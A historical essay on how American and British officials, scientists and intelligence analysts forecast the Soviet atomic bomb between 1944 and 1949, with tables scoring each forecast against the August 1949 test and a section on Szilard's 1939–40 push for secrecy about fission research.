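Roosevelt then said he favoured complete exchange with the British after the war, with the two countries using the bomb jointly or not at all. Bush thought that so close a partnership, formed without considering the rest of the world, might badly damage relations with Russia, but he did not say so because Cherwell was in the room. He did tell the president that scientists would publish freely after the war, that there would be great progress "all over the world", and that he hoped the Russians would take part.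 He and Cherwell both stressed that people in many countries already knew the general physics. Roosevelt had therefore heard from his chief scientific adviser that the knowledge would not stay in two countries. Bush did not record giving him a date for a Soviet bomb.

Three days later Bush took his worry to Stimson. In his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944) he reported telling Stimson that if the United States and Britain tried to hold the bomb closely, and presumably to control the peace of the world with it, Russia might make "extraordinary efforts" in secret, leading to a clash "say 20 years from now". He expected the Soviet bomb itself much sooner. "Clash" is too vague to count as a prediction of the Cuban missile crisis, which came eighteen years later.

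Stimson agreed that somebody should explore international control. He doubted that anyone could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough to examine the subject thoroughly. By Bush's account, Stimson had neither the strength nor the time to work it out himself. Bush offered to draft a brief statement with Conant. Stimson "grasped at" the offer and hoped that the paper might at least cause a pause for further study.

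On 30 September 1944, Bush and Conant sent Secretary of War Stimson a memorandum on the atomic bomb and its likely successor, the hydrogen bomb. They argued that the American and British advantage was temporary, because any country with good scientific and technical resources, most obviously the Soviet Union, could reach the same position in three or four years. Secrecy could not prevent this, since so much of the physics was already common knowledge and the rest would come out after the war. They thought that trying to keep the work secret would make matters worse, because the Soviet Union would then work in secret too and neither side would know how far the other had got. They also would not rely on control of uranium ore for as long as a decade, because a hydrogen bomb would draw much of its power from heavy hydrogen, which anyone can extract from water.

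Bush and Conant proposed that governments freely exchange all scientific information on the subject under an international organisation, whose staff would have unimpeded access to atomic laboratories, factories and military sites in every country, including the United States. Inspection was meant to answer the objection that a government could publish its physics and still build bombs in secret. They expected strong resistance to inspection but thought the danger justified the attempt.

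In *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of declassified documents, Burr (2005) reports that the historians Martin Sherwin and James Hershberg trace the memorandum to Roosevelt's "cavalier" belief that an Anglo-American monopoly could survive the war. Bush's notes fit that reading. The forecast of three or four years was good, though its accuracy depends on the starting date. Counted from September 1944, it ran out by September 1948, eleven months before the Soviet test. Counted from August 1945, when Stalin ordered an all-out effort, four years is almost exact. The Franck committee in Chicago gave the same interval eight months after Bush and Conant did.

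According to the Department of Energy account, neither Bush nor Stimson ever forwarded the proposal to Roosevelt, who died the following April. The most accurate official estimate of the war therefore never reached the man making the policy. Bush did look for another approach. Wellerstein's post *Biological Warfare* (2012), on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, discusses a letter of 24 October 1944 in which Bush raised the long-term control of biological weapons with Conant. The two men could discuss that problem more openly than the bomb, and they privately hoped to use it as a trial for the rules they would recommend for the bomb.

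### What Stimson told Truman

When Truman became president on 12 April 1945, he knew almost nothing about the project. Stimson and Groves briefed him on 25 April. Stimson brought *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), the clearest statement on the bomb's spread that any American official is known to have given a president during the war.

Stimson wrote that the United States would probably have the weapon within four months, and that no other nation could reach the same position for some years. But he thought it "practically certain" that the United States could not remain the only country with the weapon indefinitely, because scientists in many countries knew parts of the process, even if few knew all of it. The existing methods needed a huge industrial effort and materials that the Americans and British mostly controlled for the time being, but he considered it extremely probable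 that scientists would find much easier and cheaper methods and ways to use more common materials. "Smaller nations or even groups" might then build bombs, or a large nation might build them much faster. A small country might make the weapon in secret and conquer a powerful one within days. For the next few years, he thought, probably only Russia could begin production.

Stimson was right about the four months, about Russia and, eventually, about cheaper methods, since engineers made the centrifuge work in the following decade. He was wrong, or at least early, about more common materials, because every bomb still needs uranium or plutonium to start it. Small and poor countries, such as North Korea, have built bombs, but only with a state's resources, and no private group is known to have made one. Stimson gave no date for the spread to small countries and groups beyond "the future", so his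 warning about groups could still prove right. He considered a wider range of owners than the Franck committee, which wrote only about large powers six weeks later.

Stimson also wrote that controlling the weapon, both within countries and between them, would be extremely difficult and would require "thorough-going rights of inspection" that nobody had contemplated before. He said that whether to share the weapon, and on what terms, had become a primary question of foreign relations.

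In his report for the same meeting, Groves agreed that the misuse of atomic energy could annihilate civilisation, but he concluded that the United States must keep its lead, work fully with Britain and continue securing the world's ore. He also reported that the Soviet government had shown a strong interest in the project since early 1943 and was using diplomats and spies to get detailed information. American officials therefore knew that the Russians were trying to copy the bomb, but not how successful the Soviet spies were.

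Stimson did not hold consistently to his own warning. In mid-May, according to the diary entries Burr describes, he wrote that the Americans "held all the cards" in dealing with Moscow, a "royal straight flush", and that the bomb would be the "master card" of their diplomacy. He could consistently believe that the lead would end and want to use it while it lasted. But each time the Americans used it to put pressure on the Russians, it became harder to offer them a share in control.

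### The Interim Committee, May and June 1945

Early that May Stimson formed the Interim Committee to advise on using the bomb and on atomic policy after the war. Its members included Bush, Conant and James Byrnes, whom Truman was about to appoint Secretary of State. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence advised the committee on the science.

The forecasts available to the members varied widely. Bush and Conant had estimated that another country could catch up in three or four years, while Groves, who attended as a guest, thought the Soviet Union would need twenty. On 31 May most of those present thought the United States should protect its secrets for now but conceded that it could not keep them long. According to Atomic Archive's summary, they believed it was only a matter of time before another country, presumably Russia, could make the bomb.

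The next day they heard from four companies that had built or equipped the plants, and asked each how long the Soviet Union would take to do the same. The minutes give a separate answer for each process:

| Company | Process | Time the Soviet Union would need |
|---|---|---|
| DuPont (Walter Carpenter) | Reactors that make plutonium | At least four or five years |
| Tennessee Eastman (James White) | Electromagnetic enrichment | Doubted that Soviet equipment could be precise enough |
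| Westinghouse (George Bucher) | Electromagnetic enrichment | About three years, with the help of German scientists and technicians |
| Union Carbide (James Rafferty) | Gaseous diffusion | Ten years from scratch, or three if spies obtained the key technology |

The committee concluded from these answers that the United States was three to ten years ahead in production, according to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*. That range obscured the most useful evidence, the estimate for the quickest route, because a country needs only one working route to a bomb. Soviet engineers took the plutonium route first and tested a bomb four years and three months after Carpenter spoke. They did not test one that also used enriched uranium until October 1951. Of the four, only Rafferty gave an answer that depended on espionage, although Groves had reported Soviet spying to Stimson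 five weeks earlier.

Byrnes did not dispute that the monopoly would end. He wanted to push ahead with research and production as fast as possible and meanwhile use the monopoly to make the Russians "more manageable", as Department of Energy historians put it. When Marshall asked whether to invite two Russian scientists to watch the July test, Byrnes objected that Stalin would then ask to become a partner. The committee largely followed Byrnes, tentatively deciding that the United States should keep its superiority while seeking adequate political agreements with the Soviet Union.

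Stimson told Truman on 6 June that every country should promise to publish its atomic work, and that an international committee with full power to inspect should check that they did. This was close to what Bush and Conant had proposed. Stimson admitted that the Russians might refuse, and he insisted that the Americans disclose nothing until the system was in place. If the plan failed, he said, the United States would have built up enough material to avoid being caught helpless.

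On 16 June the scientific advisers on the Science Panel (1945) recommended telling Russia, France and China about the weapon before using it and inviting their suggestions for cooperation. Five days later the committee agreed that Truman should tell the Russians that the bomb existed and that he expected to use it on Japan, and that he might propose later talks. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, and did not propose talks. Stalin, whose spies had kept him informed, said he was glad to hear it.

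### Stimson's proposal and the cabinet's replies, September 1945

At Potsdam Stimson had advised caution. He doubted that any system of control could work with a state that relied on secret police, and he suggested first using the American monopoly on the bomb to change the Soviet system. By 11 September he had changed his mind. In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) wrote that he still thought a change in Russia important but no longer believed that the bomb could be used to bring it about. He proposed that the United States approach the Soviet Union directly, after consulting Britain. The Americans would stop making bombs and lock up those they had if Russia and Britain did the same, and the three would agree that none would use the bomb unless all consented. They would also share the peaceful benefits of atomic energy. Stimson did not propose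 to hand over the design of the bomb.

He argued that whether the Russians took four years or twenty to build the bomb mattered much less than whether they would be cooperative partners when they had it.

Truman put the proposal to his cabinet on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office, and asked for written replies. Patterson agreed completely with Stimson in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*. He reported that the scientists, industrialists and army officers closest to the work had no doubt that Russia could build the bomb without help in four to twenty years. He concluded that the monopoly would end within twenty years "at the outside" and said this fact should guide policy. Wallace, now Secretary of Commerce, and Dean Acheson, standing in for Byrnes at the State Department, also supported an approach to Russia. Navy Secretary James Forrestal,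 Treasury Secretary Fred Vinson and Attorney General Tom Clark opposed it.

The press described a simpler quarrel. A newspaper account of that week, *Atomic Bomb Secret*, reported that Wallace wanted to share the secret with Russia and that the Army and Navy were against it, though the civilian head of the Army was on Stimson's side. It also reported a belief that Truman felt entitled to withhold the bomb because Stalin had withheld the secrets of Soviet rocket guns and tanks. But the Americans were debating whether to offer an agreement on a weapon that the Russians were likely to build anyway, not whether to give one away, so the comparison did not fit.

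Byrnes was abroad for the cabinet meeting, but he said on 10 October that he had already "begged" Stimson not to recommend international talks (State Department, *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy*, 1945). He felt closest to Groves's position and thought the government did not yet know enough about atomic energy or the future of the world to discuss cooperation. A week earlier, Truman had told Congress that he would begin with Britain and Canada before turning to other nations.

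### Forecasts and decisions

These papers show that the leaders knew the bomb could spread. Churchill feared a Russian bomb in 1943. Truman read in his second week as president that the monopoly would end, and he read it again in September 1945, this time with an estimated range of years. The evidence is weakest for Roosevelt, who heard that the science would spread but apparently never saw the three-or-four-year estimate because no one passed it on to him.

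Some of the forecasts were bad. Groves's estimate that the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb was five times too long, and it was probably the source of the upper end of the four-to-twenty-year range that Patterson gave Truman. A range that wide could justify planning for either an early or a late Soviet bomb. The officials also had good reason to consider espionage, but they mostly asked how fast Soviet industry could copy the plants without help.

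Yet the forecasts do not explain the policies that officials favored. Churchill and Bush both expected the Russians to try for the bomb. Churchill concluded that Britain and the United States should keep tight control of it, while Bush concluded that doing so would provoke an arms race. Patterson was willing to plan on Russia taking twenty years, but he still wanted to approach Moscow because he was thinking about what would happen after that. Byrnes had heard the contractors say that Russia might need as little as three years, and he still wanted to wait. Stimson reversed his position between July and September, though the record shows no new estimate of the date. The officials disagreed mostly about whether Stalin would accept inspection and whether an American lead would make him more or less willing to accept it.

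It is harder to show that they decided wrongly. Bohr and Bush thought an early offer might build trust, but Roosevelt and Truman made none before Hiroshima, so nobody can say how Stalin would have answered. He already had his spies' reports and a small bomb project, and he might have taken an offer as a trick or a sign of weakness. In July, Stimson had thought the Soviet government could not submit to real inspection without changing its basic nature. But the Americans could have found out how Stalin would respond without giving up much, since Stimson's proposal did not require them to reveal anything about how to make a bomb.

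## Forecasts of the Soviet bomb, compared with August 1949

The physicists and officials who expected a Soviet bomb predicted it would arrive anywhere from 1947 to 1965 or later. The Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949, so any forecast that gave a date or an interval can be checked. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin collected the best-known forecasts from the years after Japan surrendered and concluded that nearly all were wrong. These forecasts came from General Groves and the physicists Leo Szilard, Robert Oppenheimer, Arthur Compton, Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz. Gordin also quotes Arthur Vandenberg, the leading Republican senator on foreign policy, and William Laurence, a journalist whom the army had allowed inside the Manhattan Project.

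The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the small agency that preceded it until 1947 also made forecasts of the Soviet bomb. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), by a CIA historian, traces these and gives one from Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee. A conference of scientists and educators in Denver made another, which the *New York Times* reported on 10 December 1945.

The errors below are the number of months between the forecast date and the test. A plus sign means the forecast was too late, and a minus sign means it was too early. Where a forecaster named only a year, the error is a range covering January to December of that year.

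| Forecaster | Date | Access to secrets | Stated interval | Implied date | Error in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | 30 Sep 1944 | Full | 3 or 4 years | Sep 1947 to Sep 1948 | −23 to −11 |
| Walter Carpenter, DuPont | 1 Jun 1945 | Built the plutonium plant | At least 4 or 5 years | Jun 1949 to Jun 1950 | −3 to +9 |
| Franck committee | 11 Jun 1945 | Chicago laboratory | 3 or 4 years after the first demonstration | Aug 1948 to Aug 1949 | −13 to −1 |
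| Patterson, War Department | Late Sep 1945 | Full | 4 to 20 years | Sep 1949 to Sep 1965 | +1 to +193 |
| Groves | 28 Sep 1945 | Full | 5 years with a major effort; otherwise 7 to 10 | Sep 1950; Sep 1952 to Sep 1955 | +13; +37 to +73 |
| Groves | 9 Oct 1945 | Full | 5 to 20 years | Oct 1950 to Oct 1965 | +13 to +193 |
| Szilard | 18 Oct 1945 | Chicago laboratory | 6 years | Oct 1951 | +26 |
| Groves | 29 Nov 1945 | Full | 15 to 20 years, in complete secrecy | Nov 1960 to Nov 1965 | +135 to +195 |
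| Denver conference | 10 Dec 1945 | Mixed | 3 to 5 years | Dec 1948 to Dec 1950 | −9 to +15 |
| Senator Vandenberg | 10 Dec 1945 | Little | Perhaps 2 years | Dec 1947 | −21 |
| Senator Vandenberg | 18 Apr 1946 | Little | No more than 5 years | By Apr 1951 | Up to +20 |
| Bethe and Seitz | 1946 | Wartime project physicists | 5 years | 1951 | +16 to +28 |
| CIA | 31 Oct 1946 | Secret intelligence | – | 1950 to 1953 | +4 to +52 |
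| CIA | 1 Jun 1947 | Secret intelligence | – | Jan 1950 at the earliest | +4 |
| CIA | 15 Dec 1947 | Secret intelligence | – | Not before 1951; doubtful before 1953 | +16; +40 |
| Oppenheimer | 14 Apr 1948 | Directed Los Alamos | "A long time to come" | None | No score possible |
| Arthur Compton | 1 May 1948 | Directed the Chicago laboratory | At least 4 years; perhaps not before 1970 | May 1952; 1970 | +32; +244 |
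| British Joint Intelligence Committee | 23 Jul 1948 | Secret intelligence | – | Jan 1951 | +16 |
| CIA | 20 Sep 1948 | Secret intelligence | – | Mid-1950 at the earliest; probably mid-1953 | +10; +46 |
| William Laurence | 6 Nov 1948 | Official reporter | About 4 years | Nov 1952 | +38 |
| US joint intelligence committee | 1 Jul 1949 | Secret intelligence | – | Mid-1950 at the earliest; probably mid-1953 | +10; +46 |

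The Franck committee's longer estimate, four years from Hiroshima, ended 23 days before the Soviet test. The CIA's analysts were much further off, although they made their forecast on 20 September 1948, only eleven months before the test. They gave mid-1953 as the probable date, which was 46 months too late. Even their earliest date, mid-1950, was ten months too late.

Only three forecasts allowed for a test in August 1949: Carpenter's, the Denver conference's, and Senator Vandenberg's, whose upper limit was April 1951. All three were made before May 1946. Every later forecast that can be scored put the earliest possible date in 1950 or later, so forecasters did worse as the test approached. These are the forecasts that historians have found and chosen to quote, so their average is weak evidence of what most informed people believed.

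Some forecasts gave no date. Oppenheimer wrote in April 1948 that the Soviet Union would not have a bomb "for a long time to come". When a lawyer read this to him at his 1954 security hearing, Oppenheimer called it "a bad guess". President Truman thought the Russians would "never" match the American achievement, according to an essay in War on the Rocks.

### What it meant to "have the bomb"

Many of the forecasts clustered around five years, which made them look more reliable than they were. Gordin argues that the forecasters were often predicting different things. "Having the bomb" could mean knowing how to build one, running a reactor, making fissile material, testing a device, holding a stockpile or being able to attack an American city. Most forecasters did not say which they meant, and they reached similar numbers for different and sometimes contradictory reasons.

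Vandenberg wrote in December 1945 that Russia could "work out this atom science" in perhaps two years. Four months later he wrote that the American "secret" would probably last no more than five years. Both statements were about knowledge, much of which Soviet spies had already sent home, so both estimates were too late if he meant the science. If he meant a bomb, two years was much too early, because the first Soviet test came in August 1949.

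How well the CIA did also depends on the definition. In October 1946, its analysts wrote that the Soviet Union might develop a bomb "to the stage of production" between 1950 and 1953, and could have a stockpile by 1956. Burr (2009) notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953. As a forecast of production, the 1946 estimate was fairly good. But by 1948 the analysts were giving almost the same dates for the first explosion, which normally comes years before an arsenal.

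In the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, also told Truman that the Russians would have at most 20 bombs in 1955 if they completed their first in 1953, or 50 if they completed it in 1950. The usual estimate for 1955 is about 200, so the CIA was wrong about more than the date of the first bomb.

Gordin also notes that people who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949, so it had come to mean five years from whenever they were speaking. Arthur Compton, for example, was one of the scientists at the Denver conference, which expected other countries to have the bomb between the end of 1948 and the end of 1950. In May 1948 he told a reporter that the Russians would need at least four more years and that he would not be surprised if they had no bomb before 1970. Compton may not have agreed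 with every figure in the Denver statement, but the change is large.

The CIA does not fit this pattern, because its analysts settled on a year and failed to revise it. Steury shows that they gave a range of 1950 to 1953 in October 1946. They then kept 1953 as the likely date through 1947, 1948 and the summer of 1949, as the interval shrank from seven years to four. Gordin interprets the same range in the CIA's September 1948 memorandum as five years counted from the first explosions and five years counted from the memorandum, but the range was by then almost two years old.

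### Groves, the ore monopoly and Stalin

Groves gave three estimates in the autumn of 1945, each longer than the last. At a War Department meeting on 28 September, he estimated that the Soviet Union would need three years to learn the science, assuming it had efficient administrators and German scientists, and five years of "major effort" to solve the industrial problems. With normal peacetime priorities, it would need seven to ten years. The three years and the five must have overlapped, because a major effort lasting eight years would be slower than the seven-year minimum under normal priorities.

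Groves's five-year figure is more revealing than the ten-year figure that Gordin treats as his estimate. Groves expected an all-out Soviet effort to produce a bomb by September 1950, and Stalin had ordered such an effort the month before Groves gave the estimate. That date was only thirteen months late, closer than the forecasts of Szilard or of Bethe and Seitz. Groves had a reasonable idea of how fast the Russians could build a bomb, but he wrongly assumed that they would not work that fast.

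In October he told a House committee that a powerful country would need five to twenty years, depending on how "all-out" its effort was and how far it ignored security. In November he told a Senate committee that the Russians would probably need twenty years if they worked in complete secrecy. His public reasons for these figures were the damage the war had done to Soviet industry and his low opinion of Soviet engineers.

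Groves also had a reason he could not discuss. He knew that the Combined Development Trust, the Anglo-American body that bought up ore, controlled nearly all the uranium anyone had found. Gordin puts its share at 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. Few geologists had looked for uranium before the war, because it was used mainly as a yellow pigment. After the war, prospectors found that the metal is fairly plentiful. Steury describes only a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, which he defines as at least 50 per cent uranium. Soviet engineers often had to use ore with as little as 1 or 2 per cent, so they processed much more rock for every ton of metal.

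The monopoly slowed the Soviet programme, but it did not cover the territory that the Soviet army occupied. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, wrote in a note on the joint intelligence estimate of 1 July 1949 that the Soviet Union was obtaining about 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year. Of this, 470 to 700 tons came from abroad, mainly from Saxony in eastern Germany and from Czechoslovakia. Arneson expected the Soviet Union to exhaust the Saxon deposits in about a year, but mining in eastern Germany continued until 1990.

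Gordin argues that Groves correctly identified the obstacles but failed to account for Stalin. Normally, a ruined economy could not build a nuclear industry while also feeding its people and keeping a large army. But Stalin could put the bomb ahead of civilian needs without facing unrest, send prospectors across Central Asia, and take heavy industry from Central and Eastern Europe for the chemical plants.

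Some of the physicists had noticed this power when discussing defense against atomic attack. Franck and colleagues observed that a country could protect itself more easily if its government had unlimited power to move people and factories. Szilard told a Senate committee in December 1945 that the United States would need ten years and $20 billion a year to disperse its industry and population, while the Soviet Union would need only two or three years. By the same reasoning, a government able to move whole industries could also build new ones quickly, though they did not say so.

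### How the CIA arrived at 1953

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates was responsible for judging when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. Its nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section. The office had no agents in the Soviet Union. Its analysts had hoped to follow Soviet research through published papers, but Soviet scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear subjects. The analysts instead worked from the supply of ore, the size of Soviet industry and the American timetable.

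In their estimate of June 1947, the analysts believed that the Soviet Union had, at best, a very small pilot reactor, like the one that Fermi's team had started in Chicago in December 1942. The Americans had taken thirty-one months to get from that reactor to the test in New Mexico. Counting thirty-one months from June 1947 gave the analysts January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit". Steury concludes that American experience was not a valid guide to the Soviet timetable, but it was a good guide to the pace. The first Soviet reactor had started in December 1946, and the Soviet test came thirty-two months later. The forecast was too late because the analysts counted from June 1947, six months after that reactor started.

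The forecasters had better evidence than they used. In December 1946 a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that his factory was making 500 kilograms of distilled calcium a day. Pure calcium can separate uranium metal from its ore. By January 1947 the factory was shipping about 30 tons a month, while the United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Nobody knew of a non-nuclear use for so much calcium. Later that year the source supplied shipping papers for rail cars bound for a Soviet uranium plant at Elektrostal, near Moscow, and CIA tests confirmed that the calcium was suitable. Wartime aerial photographs of the factory supported the production figures.

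The analysts calculated from the calcium shipments that the Soviet Union could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, enough for a serious reactor programme. They rejected this estimate because prewar geological surveys suggested that the country had only about 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserve, too little to support such a programme. The Soviet Union was in fact already mining low-grade ore in the Urals.

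In the summer of 1948, the CIA learned that Soviet ore reserves were larger than it had thought. Hillenkoetter's July memorandum to Truman raised the estimate of how many bombs the Russians might make but kept mid-1953 as the probable date of the first one. That made sense if something other than ore was delaying the first bomb. The analysts had a report that the Soviet leadership had been "seriously disturbed by the lack of progress" in the summer of 1947, and they believed that Western export controls were leaving Soviet laboratories short of equipment.

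By July 1949, Arneson wrote, reliable intelligence supported what had been "educated guesses". The Soviet Union was making large amounts of heavy water, which some reactors use to slow neutrons, and it seemed to have finished a plant for extracting plutonium. If it relied only on heavy-water reactors, it could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. Other reactors use graphite instead, and Arneson reported not even low-grade rumours of suitable Soviet graphite, though he would not rule it out. In fact the Soviet Union made the plutonium for its first bomb in a graphite reactor. The extraction plant should have been a strong warning, but Arneson thought the Russians might have built it before they had anything to process, as the Americans had done.

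Eight weeks later the Soviet Union tested its bomb. On 3 September, an American aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive particles. Hillenkoetter's first account to Truman, the *Report of Surveilance* of 9 September, listed an atomic explosion first among four possible causes, ahead of a volcano, gases from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Russian plant. On 20 September, Vannevar Bush and other experts sent the head of the Air Force their findings on the evidence. Burr reports that Bush and Oppenheimer agreed that the particles came from a bomb. A paper CIA analysts finished the same day still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Truman announced the test three days later.

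On 17 October, Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, told the congressional committee on atomic energy that the agency had been wrong by only "a few months". He was measuring from mid-1950, which his analysts had called the earliest possible date. Senator Brien McMahon, the chairman, read out the most probable date, mid-1953, and his Republican colleague Eugene Millikin called the forecast a "very bad mis-estimate". A week later, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) also compared the test with mid-1950 and omitted mid-1953. According to the estimate, a Soviet production reactor must have started running in about October 1948, within weeks of the memorandum that forecast a bomb in mid-1953.

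### Why American intelligence got it wrong

On 29 September 1949, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of an "almost total failure", because the estimates of Soviet ore had depended entirely on geological reasoning. Steury's evidence of mining in the Urals comes from Charles Ziegler, a Brandeis University anthropologist who reconstructed the early history of American nuclear intelligence and examined the belief in the ore monopoly. Steury rejects a claim by the former Soviet spymaster Pavel Sudoplatov that Soviet deception had misled the Americans about ore; they misled themselves with surveys that looked like hard data.

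Other explanations concern organisation. Steury observes that the Office of Reports and Estimates wrote about eighty estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them on the Soviet bomb, because it was busy with Berlin, Italy and the wider question of Soviet intentions. Gordin emphasises secrecy, which prevented agencies from combining what they knew and let each choose the evidence that suited it. The Air Force, which would deliver the American bombs, favoured an early date for the Soviet bomb, and the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, favoured a later one.

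Historians disagree most about why American intelligence, which had correctly concluded during the war that Germany was far from a bomb, gave no warning of the Soviet one five years later. Houghton, who has written a dissertation and a book on this reversal, points out that scientific intelligence is unusually hard because it has to judge what a country might do in the future, whereas military intelligence can count tanks. His book attributes the later failure largely to the loss of centralised control over atomic intelligence. In the Texas National Security Review's *Book Review Roundtable*, Gallagher and Rovner reply that the government had shut scientific experts out after the war and so kept its mistaken assumptions.

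Neither explanation fits the Bitterfeld case well. The report about the calcium reached the right office, so centralisation would have added little, and the people who discounted it were trained scientists. It is also unclear whether outside experts would have corrected them. Compton and Oppenheimer were among the best-qualified scientists in the country, but their forecasts in the spring of 1948 were at least as inaccurate as the CIA's. The analysts made a simpler mistake: they rejected good evidence that conflicted with their one strong belief, about ore.

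### Did the best-informed people do worst?

Gordin concludes that people with more access to secrets tended to expect a later Soviet bomb, and that people with less access came closer but still expected it too late. The contrast between Groves and Szilard fits this pattern, as do the forecasts of Compton and Oppenheimer.

Bush and Conant knew as much about the project as anyone in 1944, yet their forecast missed by less than two years. Bush chaired the committee that supervised Groves, and both men had told Stimson not to rely on control of ore. Carpenter's company had built the plutonium plant, so he knew the industrial difficulties at first hand, and his estimate of "at least four or five years" was as good as the Franck committee's. Gordin leaves out all three because he starts with the Japanese surrender, but their forecasts show that someone could know all the secrets and still be nearly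 right.

People with little access were not consistently better either. Vandenberg's forecast went from two years to as many as five within a few months, and Laurence's was 38 months late. Gordin also counts the CIA among those outside the Manhattan Project's inner circle, although many of its analysts had come from the project. If they count as insiders, his rule fits the years after 1945 better than he claims, but the wartime exceptions remain. There were only about a dozen forecasters, so the rule is at most a tendency. How each person judged Soviet industry seems to have mattered more than access, since Groves and Bush knew the same secrets but their forecasts differed by some sixteen years.

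Gordin also denies that the physicists deserve much credit for their shorter estimates. The Soviet delays came from the shortage of uranium, the state of heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians, the obstacles Groves had named, rather than from the physics, which Soviet scientists had begun working on during the war. On this account, the physicists underestimated these obstacles and also did not foresee how brutally Stalin would overcome them, and the two errors roughly cancelled out.

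The Franck committee argued mainly from what Soviet scientists knew and said little about Soviet factories. Its estimate looks like the American timetable with a little added. Bethe and Seitz instead assessed each country's incentives, scientists, technology, starting point and uranium before estimating five years. They applied this method to France, China, Sweden, Switzerland and Argentina as well as Russia, so they were estimating how long a capable country would need if it chose to build a bomb.

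Britain provides a rough test of that estimate because it was a democracy, without a dictator to force mobilisation. Its government decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, five years and nine months later, with the help of scientists who had worked on the Manhattan Project. Bethe and Seitz therefore slightly underestimated how long a democracy with experienced scientists would take. The Soviet Union took four years, helped by forced mobilisation, captured uranium and stolen designs.

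## What secrecy achieved: withheld papers, espionage and the Nth Country Experiment

Besides buying up ore, the Americans tried to slow other countries down through secrecy. American physicists began withholding papers in 1940, and the Manhattan Project then guarded its plants and designs. How much this secrecy delayed other countries depends on whether they lacked information or, as Gordin argues of the Soviet Union, mainly lacked uranium and industry.

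### Szilard's campaign in 1939

Leo Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions before anyone knew how to make one. In 1935 he proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only with one another. The historian Spencer Weart, who reconstructed the campaign from private papers and interviews, reports in *Scientists with a secret* (1976) that the leading British physicists were unenthusiastic. They thought Szilard's chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and they suspected that he had taken out his patent to make money. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), which summarises Katja Grace's study for the institute, concludes that Szilard may have taken out the patent to hide the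 idea or to bring it to the military's attention, and that he achieved neither.

In January 1939, after the discovery of fission, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep work on it secret. Fermi replied "Nuts!" He doubted that a splitting nucleus would release enough neutrons to keep a reaction going. Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, which to Fermi meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction and to Szilard meant assuming that it would work and taking precautions.

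Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris on 2 February. He raised the danger of bombs and promised to cable if the physicists in New York agreed on a policy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie on another matter, mentioned that he too was studying fission, and said nothing about secrecy. The French could reasonably conclude that Fermi would publish first if they waited. No cable came for weeks, and in mid-March Joliot-Curie and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

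The Columbia physicists had found the same thing independently. They estimated about two neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5), which made a chain reaction look barely possible. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the journal to wait.

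By early April the plan was close to working. Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian refugee physicist, had cabled Halban with an improved version of it. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would send papers to journals so that authors kept their claim to priority, but the journals would delay printing until the physicists were sure that publication would do no harm. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support. A group in Washington agreed to withhold its papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep such a public subject from military experts, but he was willing to try.

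The French refused. They called the proposal "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news service had already reported that the Washington group had detected neutrons from uranium. This was a misunderstanding, since those neutrons emerge seconds after fission and are too few to sustain a chain reaction. Joliot-Curie had other reasons to refuse. He believed in open science, needed credit for discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and knew of only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group who were promoting the pact. He and his colleagues also thought a bomb was many years away, which was true of the kind physicists then imagined, using tons of natural uranium. On 7 April they sent an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission to *Nature*, which published it on 22 April.

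Weart holds that this article set off official research in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. The British physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government, and two groups of German physicists wrote to ministries in Berlin. It is less clear how long a pact would have delayed them. Several people had thought of the chain reaction within weeks of hearing about fission, and a handful of laboratories could have counted the neutrons. Once war began in September, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission anyway. If the French had agreed, the German project might have begun some months later, but the delay would probably have changed little because Germany never came near a bomb, which Szilard could not have known in 1939.

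### The papers held back in 1940

Physicists in neutral countries went on publishing for another year. In February 1940 Szilard asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own paper, whose detailed calculations suggested that a reactor would work. He also proposed paying young physicists who gave up a publication, since they would lose a chance to make their names. The American government's uranium committee did nothing. When Szilard raised censorship at its April meeting, only an admiral responded, suggesting that the physicists censor themselves.

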